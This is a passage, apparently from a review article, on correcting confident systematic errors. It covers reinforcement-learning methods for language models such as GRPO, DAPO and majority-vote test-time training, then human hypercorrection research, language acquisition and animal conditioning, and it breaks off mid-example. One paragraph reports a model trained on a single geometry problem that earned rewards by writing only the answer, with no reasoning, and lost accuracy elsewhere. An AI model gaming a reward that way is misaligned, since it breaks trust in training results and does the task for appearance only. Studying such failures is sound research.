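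In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (September 2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues counted the useful updates that individual problems produced. They trained a model with half a billion weights five times on 1,023 MATH problems, sampling answers in groups of eight. They followed 156 problems from a class that earlier researchers had called unlearnable because the model sometimes solved them but hardly improved. These problems produced an average of 2.1 useful updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems and 5.3 for easy ones. Each of the 156 received at least one update across the five runs. Thirty-five received at least as many updates as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly, so a shortage of updates cannot be the only cause.

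But the selection rule for unlearnable problems excludes those that never earned a reward, which are the most likely to receive no updates. In the same study, 64 of 292 hard candidates earned no reward in any of the five runs. A model may still be able to solve a problem that earned no reward during training. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 problems that had gone unrewarded in at least one run, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later samples.

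### Sampling more answers

The most common remedy is dynamic sampling, popularized by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The training program samples answers to more questions than it needs, discards every group whose answers all received the same reward, and fills the batch from the rest. This gives each training step more useful data, but it does not correct an error that the model makes in every sampled answer, because the program discards that question.

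Dynamic sampling is also slow. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 192 seconds of sampling per step for DAPO and 104 for GRPO. Their alternative uses a small classifier to predict the model's success rate from a question's text, and skips questions with a predicted rate below 0.2 or above 0.8.

| Method | Average score on five maths tests | Computing time (GPU hours) |
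|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9 | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8 | 905 |
| Prediction before sampling | 39.4 | 530 |

Like uncertainty sampling, this is a worthwhile trade-off for average performance. But it excludes stable errors even more strictly than dynamic sampling does, because a question with a predicted success rate of 0.02 never gets sampled. The classifier learns from sampled answers, so it also gets no new evidence about the skipped questions.

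Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, instead samples more answers to the same question. It starts with eight and, if all are wrong, adds two at a time until one is right or the shared budget runs out. This raised the proportion of problems with at least one right answer by 26%. AERO also drops surplus wrong answers to other questions, and overall it used about 48% less computation than GRPO for similar or better results.

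Whether extra samples can correct a stable error depends on how likely the model is to give the right answer. If that probability is p, the first right answer takes 1/p samples on average, which is 50 when p is 0.02 and 1,250 when p is 0.0008. Resampling is therefore more promising for lapses than for facts the model has never learned. Hou's worked examples show how much changing the prompt can raise the success rate.

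A rare success can also be misleading. In the sample-difficulty study, a model trained on a single geometry problem earned rewards for writing the answer, 40, without any reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Some hard problems also have wrong reference answers. In one, the task was to find the total cost of 14 days of pills, but the reference answer was the cost of a single day. The model correctly calculated the total, and the checking program marked it wrong.

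### Penalties and supplied solutions

Some methods create a non-zero advantage even when all the answers are wrong. Instead of the group mean, AERO uses a baseline of (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of right answers out of n. If all eight sampled answers are wrong, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so each answer's reward of 0 is below the baseline and its advantage is negative.

A penalty on a wrong answer carries much less information than a correct label. Suppose the model gives the Tesna a probability of 0.98 and the Orla, the correct answer, 0.01, with all other rivers sharing the last 0.01. If the eight samples all name the Tesna and each gets an advantage of −1, the Tesna's score falls by 0.02 units and the Orla's rises by 0.01. A correct label would lower the Tesna's score by 0.98 and raise the Orla's by 0.99. The penalty also raises the scores of the other wrong rivers in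 proportion to their probabilities, so any that were more probable than the Orla would gain more. *GRPO++* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2025) scales the penalty to the model's confidence, which a later section discusses.

Entropy-shaped advantages use the model's uncertainty at each token instead of differences in reward. Yu and colleagues describe RL-ZVP, which builds non-zero advantages from token entropy when all the rewards in a group are the same. The effect on a confident error depends on the formula. A penalty that grows with entropy would barely penalize a wrong name with low entropy, whereas one that shrinks as entropy rises would fall mainly on that name, but neither would give the model the right name.

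An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a reason to focus on uncertain tokens in long solutions. They took 2,460 problems their model had solved and randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution. Replacing the tokens with the highest entropy reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing those with the lowest, perhaps because a model often chooses its approach at uncertain points. A confident wrong result may therefore follow from an uncertain choice earlier in the solution, and training could change that choice. This does not apply to a one-word answer, which has no earlier steps.

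The paper's own method, EP-GRPO, compares each token's probability with its probability under the reference model. When every answer in a group is wrong, it penalizes most heavily the tokens that have become more probable since training began. That should help against errors that grow more confident during training. An error that already had a probability of 0.98 under the reference model and has stayed there should receive little penalty.

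Penalizing every step of a wrong answer equally also makes its correct steps less likely. Yu and colleagues used another language model to check each step separately in a sample of 500 problems, and 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions were classified as correct.

Of these remedies, only supplying a correct solution can teach the model an answer it never samples. Chakma and colleagues list methods that give the model the beginning of a correct solution or extra information about the problem. This makes the model more likely to finish correctly, so its samples produce mixed rewards again. Yu and colleagues describe another approach, which uses a language model to repair failed solutions and then trains on the repaired versions.

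A partial solution works best for a problem with several steps. For a question about a single fact, the beginning of the answer either contains the fact or gives little help. If it contains the fact, all eight samples may be right, and the advantages are zero again. Training directly on the full answer avoids this, but that is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the large corrections and the risk of forgetting described in the previous section.

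### When agreement is the reward

GRPO normally needs correct labels for its rewards. If none are available, the model's most common answer can serve as the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. They sampled 64 answers per question, used the most common one as the label, and trained on 32 of them.

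Suppose six of eight samples name the Tesna and two name the Orla. The mean reward is 0.75 under the majority vote and 0.25 under true labels, and the standard deviation is 0.433 in both cases.

| Answer | Samples | Advantage, majority reward | Advantage, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesna (wrong) | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Orla (right) | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

The majority reward reverses every sign, so training makes the error more probable and the right answer less probable. Once all eight samples name the Tesna, the updates stop, and the error is now confident and systematic. Labelled GRPO would also stop at that point, but in earlier rounds it would have trained the model towards the Orla.

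Taking more samples does not correct a majority vote when the wrong answer is the more probable one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. In the first, the right answer is more probable but loses the vote by chance, a risk that falls exponentially as the number of samples rises. In the second, the wrong answer is more probable, and extra samples make it win more reliably. If the right answer has a probability of 0.25, it wins the vote about 5% of the time with nine samples and 0.1% of the time with 33.

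Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can generally identify a decisive wrong majority without outside supervision, because it looks as reliable as a decisive right one. Their method makes training more cautious when the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests, so close votes are worth handling carefully, but it still treats a unanimous wrong vote as reliable.

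The problem arose before language models, in pseudo-labelling. A classifier trains on its own predictions as if they were correct labels, often only on the most confident ones. Training on a confident error reinforces it, which researchers call confirmation bias.

### Why majority rewards often work

Despite this risk, Zuo and colleagues used the method to raise the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four benchmarks from 31.1 to 54.9. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the same questions.

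They attribute part of this success to wrong answers differing from one another. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the majority answer was initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero as long as it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. The base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong answers differed from it.

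Confident systematic errors lack this protection. If all eight answers name the Tesna, none of the rewards are correct. If only two of eight wrong answers agree and the other six all differ, six of the rewards are correct, but the two matching answers each get an advantage of +1.73. Training can therefore push the model towards one particular error even when most rewards are correct.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points across six models, compared with gains of 7 to 40 points on MATH-500. The smaller gains could be because GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers can't scatter as widely, or because the models lack the knowledge to answer them. Part of the gain in maths may come from shorter answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, one model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with responses capped at 3,072.

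Some initially wrong majorities became right. If training had only moved each question towards its initial majority answer, final accuracy could not have exceeded that of the initial vote. A small Qwen model exceeded that limit by more than 20 points on AMC, another set of competition problems. This is evidence that training on some questions helped the model answer others. Zuo and colleagues do not report how strong the wrong majorities were, so the corrected errors may have been mostly scattered ones.

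Hou's experiments with faulty checking programs also help explain why the kind of error matters. When the program reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect program. If a program reverses verdicts with probability ε, the average reward is

(1 − 2ε) × (true reward) + ε

When ε is below 0.5, right answers still earn more reward on average, and random mistakes partly cancel over many samples. A program that rewarded only the format of an answer kept 16% to 30% of the gain, because its mistakes all pushed in the same direction. If a question has two possible answers and most samples are wrong, rewarding the majority answer reverses every verdict on that question, so ε = 1 and the factor (1 − 2ε) becomes −1.

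### Rewarding certainty directly

Other methods reward certainty instead of using a vote. Entropy minimization trains the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens or answers. Self-certainty, a related reward, measures how far the model's token probabilities are from an even spread. Neither depends on whether an answer is right.

Entropy minimization can keep raising the leading answer's score after every sample in the group agrees, whereas a majority reward gives no further push. With two possible answers, reducing the entropy directly pushes up the leading answer's score by p(ln p + H), where p is that answer's probability and H is the entropy. The push is 0.21 when p is 0.75 and still 0.08 when p is 0.98.

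These methods often help early in training and then collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that using 16 or more samples per question hastened the collapse under both majority and entropy rewards. Benchmark scores and the accuracy of the model's generated labels fell rapidly. Training with a self-certainty reward remained stable at every number of samples but improved performance little.

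The usual theory treats each question separately and says that training moves the model towards its initial majority answer, which helps if that answer is right and harms if it is wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) adds the effect of shared weights. All the questions can strengthen a weight that favours a particular format or number, so a general bias can grow faster than knowledge that only one question reinforces. Spillover between questions then stops helping and causes collapse. Correcting an imbalance in the answers did not prevent the collapse, because the instability moved to another shared pattern.

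Several 2026 methods aim to make the majority vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single majority label discards information about the other answers, including less common correct ones. A strict agreement rule avoids many weak labels, but it still accepts an error that appears in all 64 samples.

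*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses tools to check candidate answers, which adds evidence from outside the vote. In its example of the failure, a popular false answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in each round. The tool check can overturn that answer. This works for problems a tool can check, such as calculations. Checking the name of a river would require a reliable source that contains the name.

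## How do people correct errors they are sure are right?

When people get a question wrong and then see the right answer, they correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. It suggests that confident errors, which fine-tuning on uncertain outputs leaves out, are good material for teaching. But the effect depends on someone supplying the answer. Otherwise, people have little reason to revise an answer they feel sure of, although children do outgrow some grammatical errors that adults rarely correct.

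### The original experiment

Butterfield and Metcalfe reported the effect in 2001. They had expected the opposite, because people tend to be most confident in the answers that come to mind most easily, and theories of memory predict that a strong wrong answer will interfere with learning the right one. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the right answer after each error. On a later retest, they wrote down three possible answers to each question and starred the one they believed was right.

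Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, give figures from this early work, which they credit to a conference poster:

| Confidence in the first answer | Right on the first test | Errors corrected on the retest | Old error among the three retest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 39% | 81% | 86% |
| High | 89% | 87% | 77% |

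Participants' confidence predicted their accuracy well, so confident errors were rare. Only 23 participants made errors at all three confidence levels, and the last two columns cover only those participants. The old errors had not faded from memory, since confident errors came back to mind more often than hesitant ones. But when participants produced both the old error and the right answer, they nearly always chose the right answer.

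The effect was smaller in two later experiments with Columbia University students. Students corrected 73%, 76% and 82% of the errors they made with low, medium and high confidence in the first experiment, and 67%, 71% and 77% in the second. When they had given no answer, they learned the right one only 48% of the time, less often than after a wrong answer.

Researchers usually measure the effect with a gamma correlation. They take every pair of errors in which one was corrected and the other was not, and leave out pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which the corrected error had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the uncorrected error did. Gamma averaged 0.13 and 0.16 in the two experiments. A gamma of 0.13 means that the corrected error had the higher confidence in about 57% of these pairs, so confidence predicts correction only weakly.

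### Does surprise explain the effect?

People may pay more attention to feedback that surprises them, and so remember it better. To test this, Butterfield and Metcalfe had the students press a key whenever they heard a faint tone. Some tones sounded during the second and a half when the right answer was on the screen. If surprising feedback takes up attention, students should miss more of these tones after confident errors.

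Students were more likely to miss the tone that accompanied feedback on an error when they had been more confident in that error. The gamma between confidence and detecting the tone was −0.22 in the first experiment and −0.21 in the second. Students also missed more tones when they learned that a hesitant answer was right, which should be surprising too. They were more likely to correct an error if they had missed its tone, with gammas of −0.31 and −0.30.

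The first experiment was flawed because tones were more common after rare kinds of answer, such as confident errors. In the second, a tone played during 75% of all feedback, and the same pattern appeared. But neither experiment controlled students' attention, so some other property of the questions could have made students both miss the tone and remember the answer.

Other evidence fits the surprise account. Butterfield and Mangels (2003) found that an electrical brain response associated with novelty peaked about a third of a second after feedback. It was larger for confident errors than for hesitant ones, and larger for errors that people later corrected. In *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, Fazio (2010) found that people were more likely to remember the source of feedback after confident errors and after hesitant right answers, both cases where the feedback differs from what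 the person expected.

### Did people already half know the answer?

A rival explanation is that people make confident errors mainly on subjects they know something about. Someone who confidently names Toronto as the capital of Canada has probably heard of Ottawa, so they only have to connect a familiar name with the question, whereas someone guessing the capital of an unfamiliar country may have to learn a new name.

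In *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors*, Metcalfe and Finn (2011) ran three experiments to test whether people who make confident errors already partly know the right answer. After seeing the right answer, people were more likely to claim they had known it all along if their error had been confident than if it had been hesitant. This could have been hindsight, so in the next experiment the researchers told people only that they were wrong and let them try again. People found the right answer more often after confident errors, both when choosing from a list and when producing an answer themselves. In the last experiment, they also needed fewer letters of the answer as hints after confident errors.

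Prior knowledge does not seem to explain the whole effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe used how hard other people found each question as a rough measure of familiarity. People were more confident in their errors on easier questions and corrected those errors more often. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between confidence and correction was 0.11, small but statistically significant. The adjustment is incomplete because a participant may know a subject well even if most people find the question hard. Surprise and prior knowledge probably both contribute, but the experiments do not establish how much each does.

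### Does it work in classrooms?

The effect also appears with course material, at least when students answer the same question again soon after. *Hypercorrection of High-confidence Errors in Students’ Misconceptions about Gardening* (2017) describes a survey in an introductory horticulture course at Iowa State University. Seventy-one students answered 52 questions about common gardening myths, rated their confidence, saw the right answers and then took a second quiz.

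| Type of question | Confident errors corrected | Hesitant errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 85% | 61% |
| True or false | 68% | 71% |

The difference on true-or-false questions was not significant. Prior knowledge may matter less on these questions, because students who remember that their first answer was wrong can work out the right one. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018), also set in an introductory horticulture course, found a significant effect overall. Students who knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their errors and better at correcting them, as the prior-knowledge account predicts.

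The advantage of confident errors over guesses may not extend to new questions. *Confident and Wrong* (Nebel) describes a series of classroom studies by Corral and Carpenter (2022). Students corrected confident errors more often than guesses when they repeated the same test straight away, but not at the end of the course, when the test included different questions about the same concepts. The results were nearly the same when the researchers gave the changed questions immediately after the feedback, so changing the questions is probably enough to remove the advantage, even without the delay or the teaching in between.

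### The correction has to be noticed

In all these experiments, the researchers told people they were wrong, and in almost all, they also supplied the right answer. Information that merely conflicts with an error may be much less effective. In *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions* (2015), van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues studied 114 Dutch pupils, aged about 14, who held misconceptions such as the belief that the brightest stars are the largest. Half the pupils read standard texts that explained the facts. The others read texts that also stated each misconception and said it was false. Both groups took a test a week later.

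| Test and type of misconception | Corrected after standard text | Corrected after refutation |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, confident | 63.6% | 87.8% |
| True or false, hesitant | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Open question, confident | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| Open question, hesitant | 72.8% | 76.9% |

With standard texts, pupils corrected far fewer of their confident misconceptions than of their hesitant ones, the reverse of hypercorrection. Refutations nearly closed the gap on the true-or-false test, but on the open questions they did not help pupils correct confident misconceptions significantly more than hesitant ones. Many pupils had evidently learned to reject the old belief without being able to explain the right one.

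Van Loon and colleagues suggest that there was no hypercorrection, even with refutations, because pupils paid less attention to the feedback, which came later, inside a longer text, and covered every topic whether or not they had made an error. Hesitant true-or-false answers may also be easy to correct because many of them were guesses rather than beliefs.

The pupils also chose which texts to study again. They picked only about a third of the texts on misconceptions that they still held on the true-or-false test a week later, and refutations did not increase that share. Their choices were better than random, since they picked about a fifth of the texts on topics they got right. But they passed over many errors that they did not recognize, as happens with uncertainty sampling.

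### What if the feedback is false?

Until recently, hypercorrection experiments had always given true feedback. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, sometimes gave false answers instead. In their first experiment, 29 students answered 64 questions and, after each answer, saw a word in red to remember for a later test. The word was the right answer if the student had made an error, and a plausible wrong answer if the student had been right.

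Students remembered the red word better after confident errors than after hesitant ones, with a gamma of 0.29. After right answers, the gamma was 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. The two gammas did not differ significantly from each other either, but the effect did not appear in any of the five experiments when false feedback followed a right answer. Metcalfe and Eich infer that people know more about whether an answer is true than their confidence ratings show, probably because the feedback prompts them to reconsider.

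This protection failed when people started with an error. *Memory and truth* reports another experiment, in which the gamma was 0.26 when true feedback followed an error and 0.40 when false feedback did. People therefore remembered the feedback well after confident errors, whether or not it was true.

People can remember a word they were shown without believing it. When the students in the first experiment had to give the factually correct answer, confidence in the original error no longer predicted success (gamma = 0.08). Those who had been right at first often went back to their original answer, especially if they had been confident. The students had seen that red words could be false, so they may have discounted even the true ones.

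### Confident errors can return

A correction that works after a few minutes may not last. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) had people answer science questions, rate their confidence and see the right answers. Half answered the questions again immediately and half a week later. After a week, confident errors were still more likely to have been corrected than less confident ones. But when people forgot a correction, they were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident in it.

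People can correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones and also repeat them more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a week later people correct 70 of 100 confident errors and 60 of 100 hesitant ones. If half of the 30 remaining confident errors are repeats of the original answer, 15 have returned. If a quarter of the 40 remaining hesitant errors are repeats, 10 have returned. The other failures are blanks or new mistakes.

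Fazio reports longer-lasting corrections. Confident errors that people had corrected after feedback stayed corrected a week later. The results may differ because the two studies counted different errors. Someone who has already corrected an error on one test has probably learned the correction well, and giving the right answer on that test is extra practice. A later section covers whether corrections in language models last.

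### How the brain responds to slips

People can detect some errors without any feedback. In the early 1990s, researchers found that when someone presses the wrong key in a fast reaction task, the voltage at the front and centre of the scalp dips within about a tenth of a second, which they called the error-related negativity. In a typical task, the person has to press the key for the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH, and they know which key goes with S.

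One common explanation is that the brain keeps processing the letters after the key press, so the right response builds up and conflicts with the one already made. This explanation works for slips, where the right response is available. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no competing response, so the same mechanism should produce little or no signal.

The error-related negativity does not require the person to notice the error. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, asked people to look away from an object that suddenly appeared. People often glanced towards it first without realizing. The negativity was sizeable whether or not they noticed. A later response, the error positivity, was much larger for noticed errors, and people slowed down afterwards only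 when they had noticed. Later studies disagree about whether noticing affects the negativity, and some find it smaller for unnoticed errors. The unnoticed errors were still slips, because these people knew where they were supposed to look and almost always corrected an unnoticed glance at once.

A similar brain response follows external feedback. In *Processing of performance errors predicts memory formation* (De Bruijn, Mars and Hester, 2020), people learned the locations of two-digit numbers over several rounds. After each answer, a change of colour showed whether it was right, and then the correct number appeared. The response to the colour was larger for errors that people later corrected than for errors they repeated. A different brain response, measured when the correct number appeared, did not differ between the two kinds of error. Being told they were wrong may therefore prepare people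 to learn the correct answer, though the study does not establish that the larger response caused the learning.

### How confidence affects later evidence

Confidence can also make people less responsive to evidence that they are wrong. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and rate their confidence. People then saw more dots and made a final decision, while a scanner recorded magnetic fields from their brains. After a confident first decision, their brain activity tracked supporting evidence more strongly and barely tracked contrary evidence. They were accordingly less likely to change their minds.

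This seems to contradict hypercorrection, but the second set of dots was ambiguous, and people had to weigh it against what they had already seen. In a hypercorrection experiment, participants see the right answer on the screen and normally have good reason to trust it. Confidence may therefore reduce the influence of weak evidence but increase the effect of a clear correction. The pupils who read standard science texts are an intermediate case, because the facts were clear but the conflict with their beliefs was easy to miss.

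Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, used simulations to show that ignoring contrary evidence can improve decisions if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Confident decisions are then usually right, and the evidence against them is usually noise. When confidence is a poor guide, ignoring contrary evidence preserves errors.

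People can learn from their own confidence when they get no feedback. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) trained people on a difficult visual task without telling them whether they were right (*Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*). Their choices and confidence ratings fit a model in which being more confident than expected acts like a reward. Activity in brain areas that respond to rewards tracked this difference between actual and expected confidence, and the strength of this signal predicted how much each person improved.

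This kind of learning helps when confidence tends to go with being right, but it can entrench a mistake. In *The value of confidence* (2022), Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues had people choose between options whose value they had partly learned from rewards. When the researchers withheld the rewards, people became more confident and more consistent in their choices, even though they got no new information about which option was better. If someone already prefers the worse option, this process should strengthen the preference.

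### Errors and mistakes in a second language

Language learning is a hard test because learners produce thousands of sentences and other people correct only a few. The linguist Pit Corder distinguished mistakes from errors in *The Significance of Learners' Errors* (1967), and the distinction is still in use. A mistake is a slip caused by something like tiredness or a memory lapse, and the speaker can usually correct it. An error is systematic and reflects what the learner currently takes the rules of the language to be. A fluent speaker who says "he go" by accident has made a mistake, but a learner who has not acquired the "-s" ending will say it repeatedly and see nothing wrong with it.

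The error-related negativity mostly concerns what Corder called mistakes, while confident systematic errors in language models are closer to what he called errors. The lapses that Simhi and colleagues studied in *HACK* fit neither category well. The model can give the right answer under another prompt, as with a mistake, but the wrong answer can recur whenever the prompt is the same.

Some second-language errors persist for decades. Larry Selinker called this fossilization in *Interlanguage* (1972), and noted that fossilized forms can reappear after a learner seems to have overcome them, for instance when the learner is anxious or focused on a difficult subject. In *Case and Tense in the "Fossilized" Steady State* (1998), Donna Lardiere described Patty, a native speaker of Chinese who, after about ten years in the United States, marked the past tense in only about a third of the places that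 required it. More than eight years later, the rate had hardly changed, though she chose correctly between forms such as "he" and "him" practically every time.

Patty heard correct English every day, so a lack of correct examples cannot explain her errors. Nick Ellis, a psychologist of language, has argued that adult learners often overlook small grammatical endings because other words carry the same information. In "yesterday I walked", the word "yesterday" places the event in the past, so a learner who misses "-ed" still understands the sentence and gets no sign of having missed anything.

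Corrections can be just as easy to miss. For *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, Lyster and Ranta (1997) observed English-speaking children in classes taught in French. The teachers most often responded to an error by repeating the child's sentence with the error corrected. The children responded to fewer than a third of these corrections, perhaps because these repetitions can sound like agreement. They may still have learned from the others, since a child can notice a correction without responding to it.

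### Why do children stop saying "mouses"?

Young children learning English often say "mouses" and "goed". They are applying a regular pattern to irregular words, which linguists call over-regularization. Parents seldom correct these errors explicitly, yet children outgrow them. Some researchers have concluded that the language children hear could not correct these errors on its own, so children must have innate constraints on grammar.

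Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013), in *Error and Expectation in Language Learning*, argue that ordinary speech supplies the missing signal. Suppose a child sees several mice and expects to hear "mouses", but an adult says "mice". The child's learning system can use the absence of "mouses" to weaken the link between that word and the situation, while strengthening the link to "mice". The adult doesn't need to know that the child expected the wrong word.

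Their model predicts that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" will make children say "mouses" more often early in learning, but less often later, when they know more about which words are irregular. The researchers tested children's memory for objects with regular plurals and then asked them to name objects with irregular plurals. Over-regularization rose in four-year-olds and fell in six-year-olds. The direction of this spillover depended on what the children had already learned.

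A rival theory can explain why the errors disappear without relying on failed expectations. *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5%. It proposes that children memorize irregular forms early, but sometimes fail to retrieve one and apply the regular rule instead. Hearing the form more often strengthens the memory, so the errors fade. On this view, most over-regularizations are closer to Corder's mistakes than to his errors. Critics reply that a low average can hide much higher rates for less common verbs. The theory also does not obviously predict the opposite effects that Ramscar and colleagues found at ages four and six.

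Another objection is that children do get corrections, only indirect ones. *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) found that adults often rephrase children's errors correctly, and that children pay attention to this. Marcus doubted that such evidence is strong enough. He calculated in *Negative Evidence in Language Acquisition* (1993) that a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably certain from parents' replies that it was ungrammatical. But his calculation concerns a child who learns only from whether parents react differently to good and bad sentences. A reply containing the word "mice" also gives the child the right form.

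Failed expectations cannot correct every error. The child has to hear the right word in a situation where the wrong one seemed likely, and has to notice the difference. If nobody mentions mice, the child learns nothing from not hearing "mouses". Patty's past tense is harder to explain, because she had many years of suitable examples. To explain her case, the theory needs an additional assumption, such as Ellis's proposal that adults do not attend to the relevant endings.

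### What carries over to language models

Cross-entropy training has a counterpart to surprise, since a correct label changes the model's scores more after a confident error than after an unsure one. But hypercorrection is about which errors people have corrected by the retest, and a model's scores also have to change more to correct a confident error. The human results therefore give no reason to expect one pass over the right answers to correct confident errors more often than unsure ones.

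The effect of prior knowledge may carry over to some language model errors. When people are confident in a wrong answer, the right one is often a close alternative. The same was often true of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined on TriviaQA, but less so on PopQA, where confidence was a poorer sign that the right answer was close. Telling a model only that its answer is wrong should help most when the right answer is the next most probable. In that case, the model may learn from a penalty without seeing the right answer.

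Pre-training resembles the learning that Ramscar and colleagues describe, because the model's predictions are checked against every word of the text. A text that names Velmark's river correctly gives the model an error signal even if nobody wrote it as a correction. The signal is missing if no training text contains the fact, and it is also missing after training ends. A child continues to learn from every conversation, but an ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a correction typed into a chat can change only the replies that follow.

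Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning acts more like the confirmation bias in the dot experiment, and Rollwage and Fleming's simulations support the earlier conclusion that the method suits a well-calibrated model best. In people, an explicit refutation can correct a confident misconception that a standard text leaves in place. Adding the words "this is a common mistake" to a training text would not by itself correct a model trained with a confidence gate, because the gate would still give a low weight to the tokens that state the right answer.

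The majority-vote rewards in *TTRL* are the closest counterpart to learning from confidence without feedback, and they carry the same risk of strengthening a wrong answer. These training methods have no direct counterpart to the error-related negativity. Probes of a model's hidden states come closest, but they depend on labelled answers, and standard fine-tuning doesn't use them.

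## What do animals learn when no error signal arrives?

Animals tend to keep a false expectation if they never observe an outcome that contradicts it. When they do observe one, a strong expectation usually changes more than a weak one. Animal experiments separate these two situations more cleanly than studies of people do, because the experimenter controls which outcomes the animal observes and nobody explains the mistake in words.

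### Learning from a failed expectation

Much of the evidence comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral cue such as a tone comes before something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. After enough repetitions, the animal responds to the tone itself. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a formula for this learning in 1972, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as

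ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between one cue and the outcome, roughly how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome. ΣV is the sum of V for all the cues present. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, here 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The learning rates α and β depend on the cue and the outcome, respectively. The difference in brackets, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error.

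Suppose α × β is 0.3, the tone has a strength of 0.95, and the food fails to arrive. The error is −0.95, so the strength falls by 0.285, to about 0.67. If the strength had started at 0.20, it would have fallen by only 0.06, to 0.14. If the food had arrived, the strength of 0.95 would have risen by just 0.015. As in cross-entropy training, the stronger expectation changes more but also starts further from zero, so it is still much the stronger of the two after the missed food.

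The formula also implies that a fully expected outcome teaches an animal almost nothing about a new cue. Leon Kamin demonstrated this in the late 1960s with an experimental design called blocking. An animal first learns that a tone predicts a shock. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone, and the same shock follows. When the light later appears alone, the animal hardly responds to it, even though the shock had always followed it during training. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, Kamin thought the shock no longer surprised the animal because the tone already predicted it.

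To explain blocking, Rescorla and Wagner calculated one error for all the cues on a trial, a change that *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes as slight but critical. After ten trials with the tone alone, at the same learning rate, the tone has a strength of 0.97, which leaves an error of 0.03. If the two cues gain strength equally fast, the light can gain only about 0.014. Without the earlier training, each cue would have reached 0.5.

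Blocking is well known, but *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers have had difficulty replicating it in rats. Where it does occur, it supports part of the case for a confidence gate, because a learner loses little by skipping outcomes it already predicts correctly.

A reward can even weaken what an animal has learned. If a tone and a light have each been trained separately to a strength of 1, together they predict a reward of 2, so an ordinary reward of 1 leaves an error of −1. Rescorla found that responses to both cues weakened after such trials, a result that *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls overexpectation. A reward therefore strengthens the link between a cue and the reward only if it exceeds what the animal expected.

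### A learning rate that follows surprise

John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn faster about a cue when its consequences have recently surprised them. *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* writes their rule as

V(t+1) = V(t) + αγλ, where γ = |λ − ΣV|

Here α is the salience of the cue, and γ is a learning rate that depends on surprise in the preceding trial. This formula cannot lower V when an outcome fails to appear, because λ is then 0. A hybrid version, used in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, combines the changing learning rate with an error that can be negative:

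α(t) = η|δ(t−1)| + (1 − η)α(t−1)

E(t+1) = E(t) + κα(t)δ(t)

In this version, E is the expectation, δ is the outcome minus the expectation, and α is the learning rate. The constant η sets how quickly the learning rate responds to surprise, and κ scales the updates.

This rule resembles a confidence gate, because an animal that has seen the same outcome many times almost stops learning. Suppose food has followed a tone so reliably that E is 1 and α has fallen to 0.02. The food then stops. With η = 0.5 and κ = 1, the next four trials go as follows.

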